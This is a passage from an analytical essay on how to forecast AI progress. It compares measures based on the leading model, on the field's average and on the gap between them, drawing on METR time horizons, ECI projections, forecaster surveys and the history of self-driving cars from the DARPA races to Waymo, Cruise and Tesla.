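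METR has since made its tests more like real research. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in the same week as Naam's post. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did much worse at tasks that needed judgment. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Kapoor, who co-wrote the essay on slow diffusion, welcomed the new tests and wasn't surprised by the result.

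A low 80% horizon doesn't mean the AI is of little use, either. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would prefer its latest internal model or a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, and 27 chose the latest model. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices. Both figures come from OpenAI's own staff, who don't pay to use its product. Still, people who can check an answer quickly may get a lot from a system that is often wrong, so Naam's measure is better suited to unchecked work than to research.

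Naam's comparison is a fair reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into a date for automating jobs. His claim that the charts are wrong goes too far if the forecast event is a benchmark score or a first success, because those forecasts don't depend on reliability in an ordinary office. Naam finds the AI 2027 scenario far too fast on the length of tasks, while thezvi reads METR's report on Anthropic as putting AI research several months ahead of that scenario. Both could be right, because the scenario made separate predictions about task length and AI research.

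### When the gap matters most

The gap is the best measure for predicting how competing developers will behave. A company with a large lead can delay a release for testing. In the earlier example, a leader that stopped improving would lose first place in four months if the followers kept gaining 14 points a year. Doubling its lead in points would give it only eight months.

Developers watch each other's scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other on METR's chart. The gap between developers' scores also affects how willing they are to share information. In late 2026, OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text, and proposed that developers use this measure to agree on common limits. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,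 acknowledging that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He judged that shared safety measures were worth that disclosure.

A small gap at the top can also shift the competition to price. OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 show top scores close to those of Anthropic's best models and a much lower cost for the same score. OpenAI chose those charts, so they probably favor its model. Even so, a buyer who can get nearly the same ability from several companies has less reason to care which one ranks first.

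For dangerous capabilities, the gap between the leader and the followers is the time available to prepare. If one company's model can find a new kind of security flaw, everyone else needs to repair their software before other models catch up. In December 2026, the American government and companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. thezvi's *AI #197* took this as a warning about what AI may learn to break, and argued that such surprises would be worse if closed American models didn't have a large lead. Replacing encryption across the internet would probably take years, so a lead of a few months would still be too short.

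The gap between the best model and the rest doesn't by itself show when any model will reach a given capability. Two models five points apart might both be years away from a dangerous ability, or might both already have it. The gap can also close because the leader has stalled, which would reassure someone worried about how soon the first model will gain such an ability, but alarm the leader's government. A forecast of how a capability spreads therefore needs to include when the leader will reach it as well as how long the others will take to follow.

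### What weaker systems can add to a forecast of the leader

A forecaster who cares only about the leader should still use the other systems' scores, because a single top score is a weak basis for a forecast. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 66 hours. A METR researcher estimated that adding or removing one task could have changed a result of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

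*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much one such score can move a forecaster. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Only weeks later, Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours, and she decided her forecast was much too low. She may be right, and she warned against taking the number literally. But METR's strictest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, was no higher, at 11.3 hours. The tests weren't reliable enough at that length to show whether she should have changed her mind.

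Weaker models help because they show how different abilities are connected. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the differences. Within each family of models, these abilities rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The paper then used weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve from these abilities to performance on a harder task, and checked the curve against stronger models. The method could predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from its results on simpler tests.

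Apollo Research used similar methods in the 2025 paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. Its researchers predicted a general ability score from the release date, then a task score from the general ability score. They forecast that the best agents would reach 87% on the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, but the actual best score was 80.9%. The ECI belongs to the same family, since it uses weaker models to estimate how hard each benchmark is.

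These fits need some of the weaker models to succeed sometimes. If every model scores zero on a task, the data can't show whether the leader will need five more points or 50. A new way of training can also break the connection between a measure and success on tasks. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's measure of text prediction, although it came out almost three years later. Yet GPT-5.2 was 26 points ahead on the ECI in scores Epoch AI published at the turn of 2026, mainly because of training after the text-prediction stage. A forecast based on text prediction alone would have missed most of that progress.

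Upper-quantile regression is another way to use the whole field without forecasting its average. Ordinary regression draws a line through the middle of the scores. A 90% quantile line has about nine-tenths of the scores below it. The fit chooses the line that minimises the total of these penalties:

penalty = τ × (score − line) if the score is above the line

penalty = (1 − τ) × (line − score) if the score is below it

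With τ set at 0.9, a score above the line adds nine times as much to the penalty as one the same distance below, so the line moves up. For the five invented scores of 75, 55, 52, 50 and 48, and ignoring time, the best-fitting 90% line is at 75 and the best-fitting 70% line is at 55. The 70% line would stay at 55 even if the leader's score rose to 100, so one lucky result can't raise it.

A quantile line is better than the record line when the field is large and the top scores are noisy. However, weak new models lower it just as they lower an average, so it would fall further behind the leader if developers released more small models. Limiting the fit to each company's best model would reduce this problem.

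### An older argument about jet engines

Technology forecasters had a similar dispute over jet engines. In *Measuring Technological Change* (1973), Arthur Alexander and Richard Nelson sought to date an engine's level of technology. They fitted an equation that used characteristics such as thrust, weight and fuel consumption to predict when an engine would pass its qualification test. An engine that passed two years before the predicted date was two years ahead of the trend.

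That trend ran through the middle of the engines, so an engine could be ahead of it and still be behind a rival. Critics of this approach wanted to measure the distance to the best engines available. They could do this with data envelopment analysis, which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Edwardo Rhodes introduced in 1978 to compare organisations such as schools. Under this method, an engine is on the frontier if no mixture of the others would give at least as much thrust for no more weight and fuel.

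This kind of frontier doesn't require deciding how to weight thrust against fuel consumption, so it is useful for comparing designs that balance the two differently. But it depends entirely on the best cases, so a single wrong measurement can shift it. In 2006, Lane Inman, Timothy Anderson and Robert Harmon used a forecasting version of the method and regression to predict when American jet fighters first flew, and the frontier method was more accurate. Fighters are usually designed to beat the best existing aircraft, so a frontier method should work well for them. It is less clear that it would beat regression for cheap language models, whose makers often aren't trying to set a record.

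### How the question picks the measure

Most forecasting questions about AI benchmarks resolve on the best published score, so the answers are forecasts of the leader. The AI Digest survey for 2025 is a useful test because it also asked about money and public opinion. Its 421 participants were mostly people early in their careers who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened by the end of the year.

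| Question | What settled it | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | Best score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Best score | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best score | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Best score | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | Best score | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Sum for three companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
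| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | Opinion polls | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were very close on two of the five benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. They did much worse on the two questions about society, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern by a factor of three. One year and two such questions aren't enough to prove that leaders are easier to predict. The revenue question also included an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, which probably lowered the forecasts.

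The "best score" may also be only the best score anyone has measured. The RE-Bench forecast was resolved using the score of Gemini 3 Pro, which had attempted five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had no results but might have done better, so the forecast of 1.1 might have looked less accurate if every leading model had been tested.

No single model scored above 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecast of 88% for the best model was too high. But Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run. If the question had asked about this composite frontier instead of the best model, the same forecast would have been off by only about one percentage point.

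The survey also asked about OpenAI's official risk levels, which depend on one company's models and its own judgment of them. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. They gave 40% for persuasion, but OpenAI removed the category, so that question could not be resolved.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than people who didn't, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can predict the best model's scores well and still be wrong about what those scores will lead to. For each ability, a better survey would ask when any model will reach a given score, when an open-weight model will, and when a given number of companies will use AI for that work without checking every result.

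### Several curves that fit the same past

Good data on the leader can still fit several different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, refitted METR's results with four shapes of growth in ability: a straight line, which means a constant doubling time for the horizon, two curves that allowed growth to speed up, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the existing data about equally well.

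| Shape | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three rising curves reach the nearer threshold within a year of each other, but reach the further one more than two and a half years apart. The choice between them depends mainly on the forecaster's prior beliefs. A person who works on METR's model replied that the data back to 2019 should favour the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law. The post's author added the older data and found that the curves still fit about equally well.

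The post also complicates Naam's comparison, because part of the gap between benchmarks and real work could come from how the 80% horizon is calculated. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so an 80% success rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty isn't the same as an 80% success rate on a random one-hour task. For a leading model from late 2025, the post's 80% horizon was about 110 minutes by the first definition and five minutes by the second. METR's own figure was 42 minutes, and a statistician who works with METR got roughly double METR's estimates using the second definition.

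### A forecast from the ECI

The arguments so far can be put to work on an example. Suppose someone believes that a capability will appear when a model reaches 181 on the ECI, and wants to know when that will be. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The time to the threshold is:

months = 12 × (threshold − current score) ÷ points a year

The leader has 14 points to go. At Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, that takes 12 months, until September 2027. At 16 points a year, it takes 10.5 months, until July 2027. The higher rate is reasonable too, since the record rose by 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

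Adding a lag gives the followers' date. Naam's rule of thumb gives a third kind of date, for readers who care about reliable work. By that rule, fourteen more points would be 2.8 doublings, making the horizon seven times as long. His comparison implied a benchmark horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI's models in October 2026, so a model at 181 would have a horizon of about 60 hours at 80% success. The last row of the table gives the date when OpenAI's real horizon would have grown from 16 minutes to 60 hours if it doubled as fast as the benchmark horizon.

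| Event | At 14 points a year | At 16 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| First public model reaches 181 | September 2027 | July 2027 |
| Followers reach 181, with a four-month lag | January 2028 | November 2027 |
| Followers reach 181, with a six-month lag | March 2028 | January 2028 |
| OpenAI's real 80% horizon reaches 60 hours | Mid-2029 | Early 2029 |

The prediction in the first row is the safest, but each part of it could be wrong. If luck added two points to Astra's score, the date would be 1.7 months later. The rate matters more. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Gaining 14 points would take about 23 months at the earlier pace and six months at double the present rate. The best score also rises in jumps, so the first model above 181 might come months after the trend line gets there. A company might also build one early and keep it private.

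Choosing 181 is the weakest step. Pachocki, writing about OpenAI's text-prediction measure, said it hadn't been obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new abilities at the next levels but doesn't know what they will be. If the capability appears at 176 or 186 instead, the date moves more than four months earlier or later, even with a perfect forecast of the index. A specialised model could also reach the capability with a lower general score.

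The followers' dates are subject to all the uncertainty above, plus uncertainty about the lag. These dates depend on the open-weight models of 2027 trailing the leader by as much as those of early 2026, even though the benchmarks will be different and their developers may have less access to the leader's methods. In the earlier example, where only the leader speeds up, the followers would need 16 months instead of four.

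The estimate in the last row is close to guesswork. The event is nearly eight doublings away, so if each takes 4.3 months, OpenAI's real horizon reaches 60 hours in less than three years. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's own success rates, the 80% horizon was doubling only about every 19 months, which would put the same event about 12 years away. The choice of doubling time hardly changes the estimate for the first arrival, but it almost entirely determines the forecast of when people can hand over long tasks without checking them.

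## Self-driving cars as a test of the measures

It is too early to check most forecasts about language models, but self-driving cars have two decades of results. Engineers first raced them in 2004, and executives made forecasts with specific dates in 2015 and 2016, so we can check what a forecaster could have learned at the time from the leader and from the rest of the field.

### Two races in the desert

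DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its first Grand Challenge in March 2004. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with a limit of ten hours. No vehicle finished. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how far each one got. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University's Red Team, covered 7.4 miles, while four of the 13 starters hardly left the start area.

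According to DARPA (2006), five of the 23 vehicles in the second race, held in October 2005, completed the 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours.

| | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Starters | 13 | 23 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 |
| Best distance | 7.4 miles | 132 miles (whole course) |
| Mean distance | 2.2 miles | 48 miles |
| Median distance | 0.75 miles | 26 miles |

A forecaster in 2004 couldn't calculate a rate of progress from one race, only how much further the vehicles had to go. The course was 19 times as long as the leader's distance and 189 times as long as the median vehicle's. Both ratios suggest years of work, but the leader's was less misleading. Over the next 19 months, the median distance increased 35-fold and the best distance at least 18-fold. The winner finished the course, so we don't know how much further it could have gone.

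Distance was also an uneven measure of ability. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* (2004) cites a DARPA official as saying the course became considerably harder after five miles. The top four vehicles all stopped between miles 5.2 and 7.4, and some teams complained to Popular Science that DARPA had put a steep ridge too close to the start. The 2004 distances therefore probably understated how good the best vehicles were.

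The order of the teams behind the leader in 2004 was a poor guide to the 2005 race. Stanford, which hadn't raced in 2004, won in 2005, and the Red Team's two vehicles came second and third. But the teams that came third, fourth and fifth in 2004 fell to 12th, 14th and 21st, while three teams that had driven 0.2 miles or less in 2004 came sixth, seventh and eighth.

New tests of the whole field worked much better. Just before the 2005 race, 43 vehicles tried a 2.5-mile qualifying course, and 23 of them finished at least one run. Only eight had completed the shorter 2004 qualifying course. R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage* reports that DARPA's director, Tony Tether, concluded from the new results that the vehicles would go far beyond the 2004 record. At least 21 of the 23 did. DARPA later found that qualifying results correlated strongly with race results.

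The five-minute videos that teams had submitted months earlier did too, which is a point in favour of demonstrations. However, a company's promotional clip does not get the checks that DARPA applied to these videos. At least two DARPA staff members scored each video against fixed criteria, and DARPA then visited the 118 best teams to watch three runs on a standard course.

### What Google, Ford and Lyft expected

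In 2007, DARPA held a third race, through a mock town with traffic, and six of the 11 finalists finished. Google hired engineers from the leading teams and started its own project in 2009. By the mid-2010s, dozens of start-ups were also developing self-driving cars. Understanding AI recounts what some industry leaders expected at the time.

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: his 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence | About 2019 | The project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
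| Ford, 2016: it will mass-produce a car with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford didn't build one, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year, and people still drove nearly all its cars |
| Zimmer, 2016: owning a car will "go the way of the DVD" | 2025 | Most American households still own one |

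Urmson described his remark as something his team was committed to, so it was partly a goal. How wrong he was depends on which event he meant. Some members of the public could ride without a driver about a year later than he hoped. Teenagers could not ride alone until nearly six years after his date, when Waymo introduced accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix in the summer of 2025. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that the accounts now work in eight areas of the country.

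Ford and Lyft forecast wide use, and they did much worse. An impressive test ride needed only a car that could drive itself most of the time, but a national service also needed permits, depots, thousands of vehicles and software that could handle very rare situations.

### Waymo since 2020

In 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, became the first person to ride alone in a Google self-driving car on public roads, in Austin. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, exactly 15 years after the second Grand Challenge. The service grew slowly for some time afterwards.

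Waymo's service has grown much faster since. Infobae reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026. It served five areas in late 2025, according to *Google's Waymo to open to public in five new US cities* (Molla, 2025), and 14 by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

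Waymo now serves 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A day earlier, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gave 13 operating areas. The counts may differ because one combined neighbouring places or left out areas that were still invitation-only. By either count, most of the country's nearly 400 metropolitan areas have no Waymo service, six years after it began in the first one.

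Even Waymo, the leader, has trouble forecasting its own growth. In February 2026, its co-chief executive said it was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of the year (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). It also aimed to start service in more than 20 cities that year (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026). In early December, it still served 15 areas, and its latest published ride count was about half the target. That count was from earlier in the year, so the December figure may have been higher.

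Waymo has also lost an ability, which a record line can't show. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), the company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars were driving into construction zones, resumed them in July, and stopped them everywhere in November after California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned them.

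Waymo calculates that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had. Even if the company's own analysis is right, a low average crash rate doesn't rule out a repeated failure in one situation. The DMV based the ban on evidence of such failures, citing, among other incidents, three Waymo cars that entered a closed section of freeway where people could have been working.

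Totals can mislead in the other direction. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. A chart of crashes should therefore also show miles driven.

### The companies that followed

Several early competitors gave up before they had a driverless service to sell. In December 2020, Uber announced a deal to hand its self-driving unit to another company, Aurora, and within two years Lyft and Argo AI, Ford's partner, had also given up.

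Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, got further and began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

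Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Elon Musk announced in January 2026 that some cars were running without monitors, but *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'* (Hurd, 2026) reported that the monitors were following in other cars. By August, the Austin fleet seemed to be operating fully autonomously, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (dpa-AFX, 2026) lists six cities where Tesla offered driverless rides in September.

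Remote staff still help Tesla's self-driving cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) cites five interventions by teleoperators recorded in Tesla's federal crash reports. Motorhead is a critic of Tesla, and crash reports can't show how often staff intervene on ordinary trips. The most cautious chart entry for Tesla is therefore "no monitor in the car, remote intervention possible, rate unknown".

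### Twenty months, or more than five years

Waymo opened its paid driverless service in October 2020 and Cruise opened its own in June 2022, a lag of 20 months between the first and second American companies. Baidu got permission to charge for driverless rides in two Chinese cities in August 2022, 22 months after Waymo's opening. The average lags among language models are shorter, between three and seven months.

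After Cruise left, the next American company to sell such rides was Tesla, which was much further behind. Its lag was 63 months if its January 2026 rides count, or about 70 if the chart maker waits until the chase cars seem to have gone. Amazon's Zoox opened driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, but they were free at first, so they don't count as paid service. The lag varies by almost a year depending on which of these three events the chart maker uses, even when everyone agrees on the dates.

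These lags aren't quite comparable with those of language models, which usually measure the time needed to match a score. A closer comparison is when each company reached a million driverless miles. Waymo passed a million miles with nobody in the driver's seat in January 2023. Tesla announced on 3 September 2026 that it had passed a million without monitors in its cars, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On that measure, Tesla was about three years and seven months behind.

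It's almost impossible to estimate a forward-looking lag from this. Tesla would need more than 40 years to reach Waymo's 270 million miles if it kept adding miles at the pace of those few weeks, but seven or eight months if its total kept multiplying at the same rate. Neither is a sensible forecast, and we can't tell from two early readings which is closer.

The lags are longer for robotaxis because a company needs cars, a safety record, local staff and often a regulator's permission, and needs most of these again in the next city. A company with a new language model can offer it to much of the world on the same day.

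### Miles per disengagement

For years, the closest thing to a capability chart for self-driving cars was a set of reports to the California DMV. Companies that tested there had to report how far their cars drove themselves and how often they "disengaged", meaning that the system failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by the average distance driven per disengagement.

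| Year | Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,219 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| 2021 | AutoX | 50,108 | 1 | 50,108 |
| 2021 | Cruise | 876,105 | 21 | 41,719 |
| 2021 | Waymo | 2.33 million | 292 | 7,965 |

Waymo didn't lead in either year. In 2021, it ranked far behind Cruise and AutoX, although it was already selling driverless rides to the public in Arizona. Those rides weren't in the data because they took place in another state.

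Chance explains some of the ranking. If disengagements happen independently at a steady rate, Baidu's six are compatible with a true average of about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, at 95% confidence. AutoX's single disengagement is compatible with an average of 9,000 to almost two million miles. Neither company had driven enough to show that it was the leader.

Companies also had to judge which takeovers counted. Google's first report, which covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015, shows how much this judgment can affect the count. It listed 272 system failures and 69 cases in which the driver took over for safety. Google simulated those 69 cases and found that the car would have hit something in 13 of them.

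| What counts as a disengagement | Number | Miles for each one |
|---|---|---|
| System failures and safety takeovers | 341 | 1,244 |
| Safety takeovers only | 69 | 6,150 |
| Takeovers that prevented a simulated collision | 13 | 32,641 |

The same driving looks 26 times better in the last row than in the first. Google reported all 341, but the rules gave companies some discretion over which takeovers were necessary for safety, and two companies could decide differently. A cautious test driver would also lower a company's figure, even if the software were no worse.

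The choice of roads probably mattered even more. A company could improve its figure by repeating an easy suburban route, and would seem to get worse if it moved into a crowded city centre. Waymo's figure fell from 29,945 miles in 2020 to 7,965 in 2021, as it expanded its testing in San Francisco with a new generation of vehicles. Its software is unlikely to have become almost four times worse in a year.

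The reports left out some of the most relevant driving. They covered only testing, so a company's miles dropped out once it had a permit to deploy its cars commercially. Tesla reported no autonomous testing in most years because it classed its software as driver assistance. Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, rightly argued in 2020 that the figures didn't show whether a car was ready for passengers, even though his company did well on them.

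California adopted new rules in April 2026. California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing in 2018. Companies must now provide data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Stuck cars are easier to count consistently than takeovers, which depend on how readily a test driver intervenes. The figures will still need to be separated by type of road.

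### How often the cars ask for help

Waymo and Cruise both used people to assist their driverless cars remotely. When a car reaches a blocked lane, for example, it can send camera images to a person, who might confirm that the lane is closed or suggest a way round. The car can often wait safely for an answer.

In November 2023, after a New York Times report on Cruise's use of remote staff, Vogt said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and the company put the frequency at about once every four or five miles. Two years earlier, Cruise had reported one disengagement every 41,719 miles. The two figures differ by a factor of roughly 10,000 because a request for help, such as with passing a parked lorry, doesn't mean the car has made a dangerous mistake. Disengagements matter more for safety, while requests for help matter more for the cost of running the service.

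Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If each of 20 cars needs help 3% of the time, and their problems are independent, at least two will need it at once about 12% of the time. Real requests tend to cluster, such as when a power cut turns off a whole district's traffic lights, so cars would wait longest for help when many of them need it.

Waymo has disclosed its remote assistance staffing but not a comparable rate per mile. In February 2026, it said that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. This suggests that its cars need less help than Cruise's did, but not all 3,000 would have been on the road at once, and the two companies may have used different kinds of staff for the job.

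### How well each measure did

The leading company was the best guide to who would open the first driverless service and where. Waymo had been testing cars with an empty driver's seat around Phoenix since 2017, so a forecaster who looked for the company that had got furthest without a driver would have picked the right company and the right place. The average company would have been no use as a guide, since most never sold a driverless ride. But a forecaster who ranked companies by miles per disengagement would have picked Baidu, which led on that measure in the last full year before Waymo opened its service.

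No measure of the best car's ability predicted wide service well. Ford and Lyft were wrong because they assumed that factories, regulators and passengers would keep up with a leader's progress. Weekly rides and the number of cities served are better evidence, but they became useful only once the service existed, and even then Waymo's ten-month forecast seems to have been too optimistic.

The fate of the followers was even harder to predict. Cruise had a better disengagement figure than Waymo in 2021 and was only 20 months behind it in selling rides, so both the gap and the lag suggested a close race. Neither measure could have shown that one crash, and Cruise's dealings with regulators afterwards, would help end the service. A forecaster would have done better to ask how long each owner would keep funding its company and what would happen after a serious accident.

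One industry can't establish a general rule, particularly since its companies weren't independent trials. They hired from the same few university teams, faced the same regulators and often copied one another's optimism. Household robots are probably the closest parallel, because they also need hardware, maintenance and a way to deal with rare accidents. Downloadable software could go from first use to wide use much faster. The 20-month lag and the six years since Waymo opened in Phoenix are a good reason to forecast first use and wide use separately, but they shouldn't be treated as constants in a forecast for language models.
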